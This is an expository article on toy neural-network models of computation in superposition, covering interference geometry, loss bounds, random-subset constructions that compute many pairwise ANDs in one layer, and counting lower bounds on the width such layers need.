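# Toy models of computation in superposition and how their circuits are learned

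## Superposition, interference and what counts as computing with it

Computation in superposition is when one layer of a neural network computes more nonlinear functions of its inputs than it has neurons. It works only when the inputs are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Functions whose inputs are rarely active together can then share neurons without often interfering with one another. Researchers study it mostly in toy models, which have a single hidden layer and use synthetic data, so the researchers know the right answer in advance and can inspect every weight.

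The subject grew out of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a network carries out from its weights and activations. Single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed one way this can happen by training small networks that packed more properties of the input into a layer than the layer had dimensions. Most of those networks only stored the properties and reconstructed them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) then worked out how a layer could calculate with so many properties at once. Their weights came from a proof, which doesn't establish whether gradient descent, the usual training method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce an error, would find similar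 ones.

### A layer, its features and its readout

The basic object is a network with one hidden layer. Its input x is a list of m numbers. Each of its d hidden neurons multiplies every input by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. A linear map, the readout, then forms each output as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. In symbols:

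h = ReLU(Wx + b)  and  y = Rh

Here W holds the weights, b the biases, h the d activations and R the readout. The ReLU is the only nonlinear step, so all nonlinear computation happens in the d neurons. Some toy networks have no bias, so doubling their input doubles their output.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "this text is in French" in a language model. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define "feature" satisfactorily for real networks, where nobody has a list of the true features. Toy models avoid this difficulty because the experimenter chooses the features. Each input coordinate is a feature, and so is any function of the inputs that the network has to produce.

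Proofs usually define sparsity as a limit s on the number of features active in any input, while training experiments more often make each feature active independently with a small probability p. With m = 100 features and p = 0.02, an input has two active features on average. An active feature has the value 1 in Boolean tasks, and in other tasks it may take a random value from an interval such as (-1, 1).

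### Three features in a plane

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store three features as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. The sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the value of its feature, represents an input. Each feature is read back by taking the inner product of that sum with the feature's arrow. Any two different arrows have an inner product of -1/2.

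If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, -1/2 and -1/2. The last two should be zero. These errors are called interference, and they occur because feature 1's direction overlaps with those of features 2 and 3. Applying a ReLU to each reading sets the two negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact for any positive value of feature 1. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement as a worked example, and Elhage and colleagues found such triangles in networks they trained.

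The readings become inaccurate when features are active at the same time. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, each reads as 1/2. If they have the values 1 and 0.4, the readings are 0.8 and -0.1, and the ReLU sets the weaker feature's reading to 0. If all three features are equally active, their arrows cancel, so no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

Sparsity makes such accidents rare. With three independent features and p = 0.02, an input with exactly one active feature is about 49 times as common as an input with two or three. In a smaller example, Shi and colleagues put two Boolean features on a single line, pointing in opposite directions, and read each with a ReLU. Errors occur only when both features are active, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing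 the line is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.02 its error is 25 times smaller.

The general form of interference is a sum. If feature j has direction wⱼ and the readout for feature i has direction rᵢ, then

reading of feature i = (rᵢ · wᵢ) xᵢ + the sum, over all other features j, of (rᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

The factor rᵢ · wᵢ, called the gain, scales the feature's own value, and everything after the plus sign is interference. With more features than dimensions, some interference must remain. For a linear readout with every gain equal to one, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a floor of (m - d)/(d(m - 1)) on the average squared interference between pairs of features. For three features in two dimensions the floor is 1/4, which the triangle attains.

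The condition on the gain matters because interference should be judged relative to the signal in the correct output, and scaling down the whole readout shrinks both. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with the same three arrows. With gains of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, the largest interference term is only 1/20, but with all gains set to one it is 1/2.

A neuron can respond to several features even when their directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so there is no interference. Superposition means having more features than dimensions, with overlapping directions. It concerns those directions and how well one can read the features back.

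### Storing, computing and compressed computation

In the triangle, the hidden plane is narrow, but the readout ends in a ReLU for each feature. Hänni and colleagues point out that such a readout is itself a layer of m neurons. The network therefore has as many nonlinear units as features, and they only clean up values supplied at the input, so this is storage in superposition. Such storage needs little width, because for a fixed number of active features, the number of directions a layer can hold with small overlaps grows exponentially with its width.

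In computation in superposition, a layer computes more functions than it has neurons. One neuron can compute the logical AND of two Boolean inputs as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ - 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair among 100 inputs this way would take 4,950 neurons, one per pair. Hänni and colleagues prove that for sparse inputs, a layer can use far fewer than one neuron per pair when the number of inputs is large. This works even when each input has its own coordinate, so that only the functions computed in the hidden layer share neurons.

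Whether a layer has computed a function depends on what kind of readout is allowed. Hänni and colleagues require a linear readout, because one containing ReLUs could do the computing itself, which would make the neuron count meaningless. The readout must also be within a small ε of the function's true value on every admissible input. They reject a weaker rule, which would require only that some flat boundary separate the inputs where the function is 1 from those where it is 0, because the margin at such a boundary can be arbitrarily thin. They show that in some cases two features pass this weaker test, yet no further layer of neurons can make their AND pass it.

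In compressed computation, an experimenter trains a layer with fewer neurons than the functions it has to compute, then examines what it learns. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses the elementwise ReLU task, with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 100 outputs, where output i should equal ReLU(xᵢ). Each input and each output has its own coordinate, so only the hidden layer is too small. The narrow layer does not determine how the network handles the task. The network might spread all 100 functions over the 50 neurons, or it might compute 50 of them and ignore the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a 2025 workshop paper by Bhagat and colleagues, disputes that an earlier network, which appeared to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, was really doing so.

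### The naive solution and its price

The naive solution gives one neuron to each of d functions and ignores the other functions. Its functions share no neurons, so it is the obvious baseline for any network said to share neurons between functions.

If active inputs in the elementwise ReLU task are uniform on (-1, 1), an ignored feature has a mean squared error of 1/6 when active. Its output is always zero, which is correct when its input x is negative, as it is half the time. The other half of the time, x is uniform on (0, 1) and the squared error x² averages 1/3. A network with 50 neurons that computes 50 of 100 features exactly and ignores the rest therefore has an average error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature.

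Other work averages the loss from ignoring a feature differently, which changes its value. Averaging over all 100 outputs of every input, active or not, multiplies the loss by p, so at p = 0.02 it becomes about 0.0017. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average over positive inputs only, which gives a loss of 1/3 for an ignored feature. The comparison stays the same as long as the losses of the network and the baseline are averaged in the same way.

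Squared error is the natural first measure. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls it the mainstream approach in toy models of this kind, and Elhage and colleagues trained with it. On the elementwise ReLU task, however, it has a peculiarity provable with a little linear algebra.

### Why squared error does not favour sharing

If a bias-free network receives one active input at a time, always with the value 1, its m possible inputs produce m output vectors. These vectors form the columns of a square matrix Y. A perfect network would output 1 in the active input's position and 0 everywhere else, so the ideal Y is the identity matrix.

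Every output vector is a weighted sum of the readout's d columns. All m output vectors therefore lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, and Y has rank at most d. The Eckart-Young theorem gives the smallest squared error with which a matrix of limited rank can approximate another: it is the sum of the squares of the singular values that the approximation has to leave out. The identity has m singular values, all equal to 1. At least m - d of them are left over, so

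sum of squared errors ≥ m - d

The network's best output for input j is the projection of the j-th coordinate vector onto the network's subspace, because that is the nearest point in the subspace. The squared lengths of the m projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most d. The squared lengths of the m coordinate vectors add up to m, so the total squared error is at least m − d.

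The naive solution gets d of the columns exactly right and leaves the other m - d at zero, each with a squared error of 1. Its total squared error of m - d is the minimum possible, even with shared neurons.

The result for inputs fixed at 1 also holds for random values. In a bias-free network, an input of size t multiplies both the right answer and the output by t, so it multiplies the squared error by t². For negative inputs the right answer is zero, and the naive solution makes no error. Averaging over (-1, 1) gives the factor 1/6 again, and with twice as many features as neurons the minimum is 1/12 per active feature. This is the 0.083, the lowest squared error that any bias-free network of this form can reach on one active input at a time.

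Shi and colleagues state the counterpart for fully linear networks with uncorrelated features of equal variance. The same theorem applies directly to a ReLU layer, because the rank of Y depends on the number of neurons and not on how their activations were computed.

Sharing is also no worse than the naive solution on these inputs. In an example with three features and two neurons, neuron A receives features 1 and 3, and neuron B receives features 2 and 3, all with weight 1. The readout is the one that minimises squared error.

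| Active feature | Right answer | Naive solution | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, -1/3, 1/3) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (-1/3, 2/3, 1/3) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) |

The naive solution makes one error of size 1, while the network with shared neurons makes nine errors of size 1/3. Both have the same total squared error, 1, but their sums of fourth powers differ, at 1 for the naive solution and 1/9 for the network with shared neurons.

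The shared network also reports every active feature at two thirds of its true strength, which reduces interference. Borobia and colleagues' lower bound illustrates this tradeoff. With 100 features, 50 neurons and every gain equal to one, an active feature of value 1 causes on average at least 1 unit of squared interference in the other outputs, which equals the squared error from ignoring the feature. Lowering every gain to 1/2 reduces the minimum interference to 1/4 but adds a squared error of 1/4 because the feature is reported at half strength. The total of 1/2 equals the naive solution's average error, since that solution ignores every second feature.

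### Where the bound stops applying

Each assumption in the argument marks a possible way round it.

Allowing several independent features to be active at once barely lowers the minimum loss. The outputs still lie in a d-dimensional subspace, and the same reasoning applied to the average over all inputs gives a minimum of (1/12)(1 - 3p/8) per active feature when m = 2d. At p = 0.02, that is less than one per cent below the naive solution's loss. If the readout can add a constant, a network can achieve even this small reduction without sharing neurons, by setting each ignored output to its average value instead of zero.

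A bias on the hidden neurons does not change the rank of Y. A bias on the outputs can raise the rank by one and lower the bound from m - d to m - d - 1, but this change is small when 50 functions are missing.

The loss has to count an error in an inactive output as heavily as an error in the active one. If only the active output counted, a single neuron could score perfectly by adding up all the inputs and sending the sum to every output. If whole features differ in importance instead, the best policy is still to keep the d most important ones and drop the others.

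The training labels have to form the identity matrix. If they mixed the inputs together slightly, the matrix's singular values would spread out on either side of 1. The layer could then keep the larger ones, and the remaining error could fall below m - d without any sharing of the nonlinear work.

Finally, the bound applies only if the readout is linear and its exact values matter. The triangle recovers three features from two dimensions with no error when one input is active, where the bound would give an error of at least 1, because a ReLU follows the readout. The bound also doesn't apply to a task that depends only on whether each output is above or below a threshold. With a threshold at 1/2, nine errors of 1/3 are harmless, while the naive solution's single error of 1 produces a wrong answer.

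## Proof by construction: every pairwise AND in one layer

The all-pairs AND task, also called Universal-AND or U-AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of m Boolean inputs when at most s of them are active at once. There are m(m - 1)/2 outputs, but when s inputs are active, only s(s - 1)/2 outputs are true, so almost every correct output is 0. Hänni and colleagues judge a layer by its largest error. A layer can therefore do well with a small error on every AND, but the naive solution does badly because it is off by 1 whenever an AND it ignores is true.

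### What the inputs already provide

A linear readout can approximate the AND of two inputs without any hidden neurons. For inputs x₁ and x₂, the expression (x₁ + x₂)/2 - 1/4 equals -1/4 when neither is active, 1/4 when one is active and 3/4 when both are, so it is 1/4 away from the correct answer in every case. *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives this example in an online post that Hänni and colleagues later expanded into their paper.

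No other linear readout of the inputs has a smaller maximum error. For any weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the readings for "neither active" and "both active" add up to the same total as the readings for "only x₁" and "only x₂". The correct answers add up to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error is 1/4 or larger.

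The post also explains why an error of 1/4 is too large. Suppose a later layer has to count how many of two ANDs are true, x₁ AND x₂ and x₃ AND x₄. Adding their readouts gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ - 1)/2, which doesn't depend on how the inputs are paired. The result is therefore 1/2 both when only inputs 1 and 2 are active and when only inputs 1 and 3 are, although the correct counts are 1 and 0. Hidden neurons contribute nothing until they bring the error below 1/4, and a sum of k ANDs may need errors below about 1/k because the errors can add up.

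### Random subsets and a bias of -1

Hänni and colleagues choose the layer's weights at random, connecting each neuron to each input independently with a small probability q. Each connection has weight 1, all other weights are 0, and every neuron has a bias of -1. A neuron's activation is therefore the number of active inputs connected to it, minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. The activation is 0 when one connected input is active, 1 when two are, and 2 when three are.

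One neuron can't identify a pair. If its subset contains inputs 3, 17 and 42, it responds equally to the pairs (3, 17), (3, 42) and (17, 42). The readout for inputs 3 and 17 therefore averages the activations of all neurons that connect to both. These neurons are the pair's codeword, and there are dq² of them on average.

If both inputs are active, every neuron in the codeword has an activation of at least 1, and so does the average. If only one is active, a codeword neuron responds only when it also connects to some other active input. Each other active input connects to about a fraction q of the codeword. If neither is active, a codeword neuron needs connections to two other active inputs, which is rarer still. With exactly s active inputs, the average readings are:

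- 1 + (s - 2)q when both inputs of the pair are active
- (s - 1)q when one is active
- sq - 1 + (1 - q)^s when neither is active, which is roughly s²q²/2 when sq is small

Any excess over the correct answers of 1, 0 and 0 is interference. Only active inputs cause it, so the number of inactive inputs doesn't affect these averages.

### A thousand inputs and 40,000 neurons

With m = 1,000 inputs, d = 40,000 neurons, q = 0.05 and s = 3, the layer has to compute 499,500 pairwise ANDs, more than twelve times its number of neurons. Each neuron connects to about 50 inputs and belongs to the codewords of about 1,250 pairs. Each codeword has about 100 neurons. The codewords of two pairs share about five neurons if the pairs have an input in common, and usually none otherwise.

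| Active inputs in the pair | Right answer | Average reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| One | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The standard deviations come from the random connections. When one input of the pair is active, two other inputs are active too, and each connects to a given codeword neuron with probability 0.05. The neuron's activation therefore has a variance of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Averaging 100 such neurons divides the variance by 100, which gives a standard deviation of 0.03. In the general case, Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, approximates the variance of a reading as s(1 - q)/(dq) times a constant for the effect of the ReLU.

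A threshold of 0.5 separates true ANDs from false ones. It lies about 13 standard deviations above the average reading for a pair with one active input. The margin needs to be large because there are about 5 × 10¹¹ such readings. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three active inputs, and each leaves 2,991 pairs with exactly one active input. A Chernoff bound, which limits how often a sum of independent terms is far from its mean, puts the chance of a wrong answer below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each reading, even allowing for codewords of different sizes. The chance that a random draw of the weights gets any of them wrong is therefore less than one in 10,000. Mistakes on the other pairs are much less likely, and inputs with fewer than three active features are easier.

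This is a weak test, however, since the readout without any neurons also passes it. The layer's advantage is that its errors are typically 0.1 or less instead of 1/4. Among pairs with one active input, a few in every 100,000 readings still have errors above 1/4, which amounts to millions of cases. By the same Chernoff calculation, about 155,000 neurons would bring every reading within 1/4 of the right answer. Bringing every reading within 0.1 would take about 2.5 million neurons with this kind of readout, even at the best value of q. That is five times as many as it would take to give each pair its own neuron.

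One could also object that such a layer isn't really computing pairs, because each neuron simply detects whether at least two inputs in a set of 50 are active. *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* raises this objection and partly accepts it. In the worked example, a description by neurons is shorter, because a list of every neuron's inputs has 2 million entries, while a list of every pair's neurons has 50 million. A description by neurons would also be better if the subsets were meaningful, for example if an image showed a dog whenever two inputs from one subset were active. The post answers that a random subset has no such meaning, and that a description by pairs is more natural when later parts of the network use the individual ANDs.

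### Too many active inputs, or the wrong density

More active inputs raise all the readings. With the weights of the worked example, the averages are:

| Active inputs, s | Both active | One active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

At s = 11, about half of the pairs with one active input exceed a threshold of 0.5 and are misclassified as true. Raising the threshold helps while s is small enough, because a true AND always reads at least 1. But by s = 21, a pair with one active input also reads 1 on average. A true AND reads 1 when its two inputs are the only active ones, so no fixed threshold can tell the two cases apart.

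The guarantee for every input fails much sooner. With s = 4, there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ readings for pairs with one active input, and the Chernoff bound no longer rules out a mistake among them. Nearly all inputs would still produce no mistakes, so proving correctness for every input is much harder than achieving a good average score.

If the connection probability q is too low, some pairs have no codeword, so the readout can't recover their ANDs. At q = 0.005, the average codeword in the example has one neuron, and about 37 per cent of pairs have none. If q is too high, there is too much interference. At q = 0.3, each codeword has about 3,600 neurons and the readings hardly vary, but a pair with one active input reads 0.6 on average. Adding neurons reduces the random variation around that average but doesn't lower the average.

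To give every pair a codeword, q should be above about √(2 log m/d), where log is the natural logarithm. A threshold of 0.5 works only if (s - 1)q is below 0.5. In the worked example, these conditions allow q to range from about 0.02 to 0.25, though values at either end leave no safety margin.

The range of workable q values can also be empty. *Computation in Superposition*, an unsigned set of notes on the construction, uses sizes based on research on a small language model, with about 4,000 features, 500 neurons and 10 to 20 active features. Giving every pair of features a codeword would require q above 0.18, but keeping interference low would require q well below 0.05 to 0.1. At q = 0.03, only 36 per cent of pairs would share at least one neuron.

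### The theorem

Hänni and colleagues prove that the difficulty disappears when m is large enough and s stays fixed. For any fixed s and any error ε above zero, and for every sufficiently large m, there is a layer of width

d = O(log⁸ m / ε²)

with one readout for each pair, such that every reading is within ε of the true AND on every input with at most s active features. The same weights and readouts have to work for all of those inputs. The width is polylogarithmic in m, meaning that it grows no faster than a power of log m, while the number of ANDs grows as m². The result assumes that each input has its own coordinate.

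The proof sets q = log² m/√d, so the average codeword contains log⁴ m neurons. A Chernoff bound shows that a codeword's size differs from this average by more than a fraction 1/log m with probability at most about 2m^(-(log m)/3). For large m, this is smaller than any fixed power of 1/m. There are fewer than m² pairs, so all of the codewords are likely to be close to the average size.

The interference comes from neurons that connect to both inputs of a pair and also to a third. For each third input there are about dq³ such neurons, a fraction q of the codeword. At most s inputs are active, so the total interference is roughly sq, or s log² m/√d, which shrinks as the layer gets wider. Hänni and colleagues use a looser bound with s² in place of s, which doesn't change the result when s is fixed. If neither input of the pair is active, the error is smaller, and they bound it at order s³ log⁴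 m/d.

The last step is to show that a single choice of weights works on every input. For any one input, the probability that a random draw of the weights fails is smaller than any fixed power of 1/m. There are fewer than m^s inputs with s active features, so the probability that a draw fails on at least one of them is still close to zero. Nearly all draws therefore work on every input. The argument requires s to stay fixed as m grows, although a remark in the paper's appendix extends it to s growing as a power of log m.

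### Why a separating boundary is not enough

The theorem uses a standard that Hänni and colleagues call ε-linear representation, under which the readings for 0 and 1 differ by at least 1 - 2ε. They reject a weaker standard, linear separability, which requires only a boundary between the two groups of inputs, with no minimum gap.

Hänni and colleagues illustrate the difference with points in a square, whose coordinates x₁ and x₂ both lie between -1 and 1. Feature 1 is active when x₁ is above zero, and feature 2 when x₂ is above zero. Both are linearly separable, since each can be read from its own coordinate. The points (0.001, 1) and (-0.001, 1) are almost identical, but the AND of the two features is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. A change in the input of a ReLU layer changes its readout by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Because the points can be arbitrarily close together,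 no such layer can represent the AND to within any ε below 1/2.

The example as stated doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that no layer can make this AND linearly separable. Three ReLUs can compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is above zero exactly when both coordinates are. The claim becomes true if feature 2 also counts as active when x₂ is exactly zero. Either way, separability alone gives the next layer no margin.

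With ε-linear features, the next layer does have a margin. If a neuron adds two readings that are each within ε of the true feature values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, its output is within 2ε of the AND of the two features. The error can double at each step, so deep networks built this way need error-correcting layers in between.

### ANDs of more than two inputs

The same method works for ANDs of n inputs. With a bias of -(n - 1), a neuron responds only when at least n of its connected inputs are active, and the readout averages the neurons that connect to all n. A codeword has only dqⁿ neurons on average, so Hänni and colleagues increase q to log² m/d^(1/n). This makes the connections denser, so interference falls more slowly as the layer widens. With 1,000 inputs and q = 0.05, the layer needs 800,000 neurons to give each of the 166 million triples a codeword of 100 neurons on average.

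*Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* also describes how to get a triple AND from the original layer, where every bias is -1. The readout adds the averages for the three pairs within the triple, then subtracts the average over the neurons that connect to all three inputs. Apart from interference, three active inputs give 1 + 1 + 1 - 2 = 1, and two give 1 + 0 + 0 - 1 = 0. Some neurons must connect to all three inputs, so q again can't be too small.

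Any Boolean function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of ANDs, possibly with many terms. For example, the exclusive OR of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is active, equals x₁ + x₂ - 2(x₁ AND x₂). Hänni and colleagues use this to compute small circuits in a single layer. But a circuit with L successive steps can need ANDs of up to 2^L inputs, so the width of the layer grows exponentially with the number of steps.

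### When the inputs overlap

If each input has its own coordinate, an inactive input adds exactly zero to a neuron. This is no longer true when the inputs are themselves in superposition, with m features stored as nearly orthogonal directions in d-dimensional space. Hänni and colleagues then make each neuron's weight vector the sum of the feature directions in its subset. An active feature in the subset still adds about 1, but every direction in the subset also overlaps slightly with the directions of active features outside the subset, so inactive features cause errors too.

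A typical overlap is about 1/√d, with a random sign. A neuron has about qm features in its subset, so each active feature adds a total error of about √(qm/d). Once this approaches 1, neurons start responding when they should not. Smaller subsets would reduce the error, but if q falls much below 1/√d, some pairs have no codeword. The width therefore has to grow as a power of m instead of a power of log m.

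Hänni and colleagues' theorem for this case gives a width of about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million features, √m is 1,000, while the number of pairs is about 500 billion. The estimate above requires a larger width. With q near 1/√d, the error stays small only if m is below about d^1.5, so the width must be at least about m^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million features. The original post reached the same limit, and the paper's abstract also gives m^(2/3). The theorem's proof sketch includes only the claim that careful tracking of the errors leads to √m, and the simple estimate does not reproduce this for the sparse construction. The smaller width is still consistent with another theorem in the paper, which uses random dense weights, if the claim is only that some suitable network exists.

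These limits may be specific to ReLUs. *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* also considers neurons that square their input. Because (a + b)² - (a - b)² = 4ab, squares can be combined into products, and the product of two Boolean values is their AND. With r² such neurons, a layer can compute the product of any two coordinates in an r-dimensional space, which is enough to multiply the readings of any two features stored there. Since r dimensions can hold exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, d squaring neurons can handle a number of features that is exponential in √d. The post leaves open whether ReLU layers could do as well.

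### Constants, finite sizes and training

The theorem describes what happens as m grows, so it doesn't give a usable width for any particular m. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are natural, log⁸ m is about 5.2 million for 1,000 inputs, even before dividing by ε², while using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives the smaller width only above about 400,000 inputs.

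The formula for q has the same problem. A commenter on the original post pointed out that the formula gives a probability of about 2.1 for 100 inputs and 100 neurons. In the worked example it would give 0.24 instead of 0.05. The readout for pairs with one active input would then average 0.48, and a threshold of 0.5 would misclassify a few per cent of them. The construction can work at moderate sizes, but only with a q chosen for those sizes.

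The theorem also does not show whether training would find these weights. Newgas trained networks on the all-pairs AND task, and they learned a different solution, in which every neuron has a substantial weight on every input.

The choice of loss is one reason to doubt that training would find the sparse construction. In the worked example, an input with three active features makes three ANDs true, so a network that always outputs zero has a total squared error of 3. The naive solution, which computes 40,000 ANDs exactly and ignores the rest, averages about 2.8. The sparse construction averages about 97, because its small errors add up over almost half a million outputs. Scaling down the readout would reduce that total but would also weaken the true ANDs. If the loss uses fourth powers of the errors instead, the sparse construction's total falls to about 0.5, while the naive solution's stays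 at 2.8.

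## Proof by construction and by counting: chosen functions, deeper circuits and limits

The all-pairs layer computes every AND, whether or not anything later uses it. A network with a particular task needs only particular ANDs, and it has to pass the results to its next layer. Adler and Shavit (2024) study this version of the problem in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. The network has to compute the AND of each of M specified pairs of inputs. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition, so every layer has fewer neurons than features. At most two inputs are active at once.

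Adler and Shavit build a network that does this without error, using on the order of √M log M neurons per layer. They also prove that a single design that handles every such list, in every order, needs at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons.

### One codeword for both inputs

In the all-pairs construction, each input has its own random set of neurons, and a pair's codeword is the overlap between its two inputs' sets. Adler and Shavit instead start by drawing a random codeword for each AND on the list, then connect both of its inputs to every neuron in that codeword. Each of these neurons computes ReLU(x + y - 1), so the whole codeword becomes active when the AND is true.

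*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) illustrates the method with three ANDs: x₃ AND x₆, x₂ AND x₄, and x₇ AND x₉. The codeword for x₃ AND x₆ consists of neurons 4 and 10, which no other AND uses. The codewords for x₂ AND x₄ and for x₇ AND x₉ share neuron 2.

Suppose each of the overlapping codewords has two neurons. If inputs 2 and 4 are active, both neurons in their codeword output 1. One of them, neuron 2, is also in the codeword for x₇ AND x₉, so the average over that codeword is 1/2 when it should be 0. The table compares this with ten-neuron codewords that also share one neuron.

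| Active inputs | x₂ AND x₄, two neurons | x₇ AND x₉, two neurons | x₂ AND x₄, ten neurons | x₇ AND x₉, ten neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2, 4 and 7 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the two-neuron codeword for x₇ AND x₉ gives a reading of 1 even though input 9 is inactive. Longer codewords reduce the effect of a shared neuron, but they also overlap more often. Adler and Shavit use codewords of length proportional to log M.

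Because the inputs arrive in superposition, a full step of the network involves more than the ANDs:

1. A linear readout estimates every input from the activations of the previous layer.
2. A second linear map sends each input to the codewords of its ANDs.
3. The neurons add a bias of -1 and apply a ReLU.
4. A linear readout averages over each codeword to estimate every AND.
5. Another linear map writes each estimate to a new random codeword, and a ReLU removes small errors.

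Steps 1 and 2 are linear, so Adler and Shavit multiply the matrices for these steps in advance and keep only the d × d product. They do the same with the linear maps in steps 4 and 5. The running network therefore never has a separate coordinate for each input or output.

The bias of -1 needs a small adjustment for the ReLU to remove all small errors, as the proof assumes it does. A neuron connected to one active input receives 1, which the bias cancels exactly, so any positive error passes through the ReLU. A bias of -1.5 would remove these small errors, and doubling the later weights would restore the size of a true AND.

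### Inputs that feed many outputs

An input that appears in t ANDs connects to t codewords, or roughly t log M neurons. If two such inputs have no AND in common, they still share about t² log² M/d neurons by chance, all of which respond when both inputs are active. With d = √M log M, this number reaches log M, the size of a codeword, when t = M^(1/4).

For example, a list of 100 million ANDs gives a width of about 184,000 if the constants are 1 and the logarithms are natural. Two inputs that each appear in 100 ANDs share about 18 neurons by chance, which the averaging can handle. If each appears in 1,000 ANDs, they share about 1,800 neurons, 100 times the size of a codeword.

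Adler and Shavit therefore call an input light if it appears in at most M^(1/4) ANDs and heavy otherwise. They divide the list of ANDs by whether the inputs are light or heavy, and give each part its own neurons so that the parts don't interfere.

ANDs of two light inputs use the codewords described above. For ANDs of two heavy inputs, Adler and Shavit return to the all-pairs method. This produces more background activity, but few inputs are heavy. The list has 2M places, so at most 2M^(3/4) inputs, or 2 million in the example, can each fill more than M^(1/4) of them.

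For an AND of one heavy and one light input, the construction combines the methods. The heavy input keeps its random set, and the light input connects to some of the neurons in that set. This fails for inputs that appear in more than √M ANDs, because too many light inputs would share the same neurons. Adler and Shavit connect each of these very heavy inputs to a fixed fraction of the neurons in a separate block, and connect its light partners sparsely to neurons across the block.

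Two very heavy inputs active together would activate a large part of that block, so a guard neuron prevents false outputs. It connects to every very heavy input and has a bias of -1, so it activates only when two of them are active. Its large negative weights then push every output of the block to zero. If the AND of those two inputs is on the list, the part for heavy pairs computes it.

The guard works only with at most two active inputs, because a third, light input might form a true AND with one of the other two. To allow more active inputs, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network, grouped in sets of two. Each input goes at random to one copy in each set, and further guards silence any copy that receives more than two active inputs. With three active inputs, each set has a 1/4 chance of putting a given pair in one copy and the third input in the other. For 1,000 inputs, 86 sets,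 or 172 copies, leave less than a 1 per cent chance that some pair never shares a copy without the third input. For s active inputs, the width grows by a factor of order s2^s log m, so the method is practical only for very small s.

### Counting the possible functions

Adler and Shavit's lower bound doesn't depend on how a network computes the ANDs. Suppose one architecture can compute the same M ANDs in any order, depending only on its parameters. With one setting, output 1 is x₃ AND x₆, and with another, that AND appears at output 7. Each of the M! possible orders is a different function, because activating one pair of inputs shows which output belongs to that pair.

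Different functions need different parameters, and B bits can distinguish at most 2^B settings. The parameters therefore need at least

B ≥ log₂(M!) ≈ M log₂ M - 1.44M

bits. For 1,000 ANDs this is about 8,500 bits, and for 499,500 ANDs, the number in the earlier all-pairs example, it is about 8.7 million.

To convert the bound on bits into a bound on neurons, Adler and Shavit assume a fixed number of d × d weight matrices, where d is the number of neurons per layer, with a fixed number of bits per weight. The parameters then hold a number of bits proportional to d², so d must be at least of order √(M log M). With two matrices and 8 bits per weight, 499,500 ANDs require at least 740 neurons per layer. The formula for the construction, √M log M, gives about 9,300 if the hidden constant is 1.

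Both assumptions matter because a deeper network can spread the same bits over more layers and make each one narrower, while a weight with unlimited precision could store the whole list in its digits. Adler and Shavit estimate that the construction needs only a constant number of bits per weight on average if the network unpacks compressed weights as it runs, or order log log M bits in an ordinary number format.

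The bound survives if the network makes mistakes, provided that it gets more than half of M test inputs right, each of which activates one pair on the list. Adler and Shavit choose orders that differ from one another on so many test inputs that even a partly wrong network matches the correct order better than any other. If the network may fail on 10 per cent of the test inputs, the minimum for 1,000 ANDs falls from about 8,500 bits to about 6,600. The choice of test inputs matters because, if the test used every possible pair and the list contained only a few of them, a network that always output zero would nearly always be correct.

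The same limit applies to a task that involves no logic. In what Adler and Shavit call the neural permutation problem, the network only has to rearrange m features into a given order. There are m! possible orders, so this also takes on the order of √(m log m) neurons. The network needs this width to encode where each feature goes, whereas a layer can store m sparse features with a width of only order log m.

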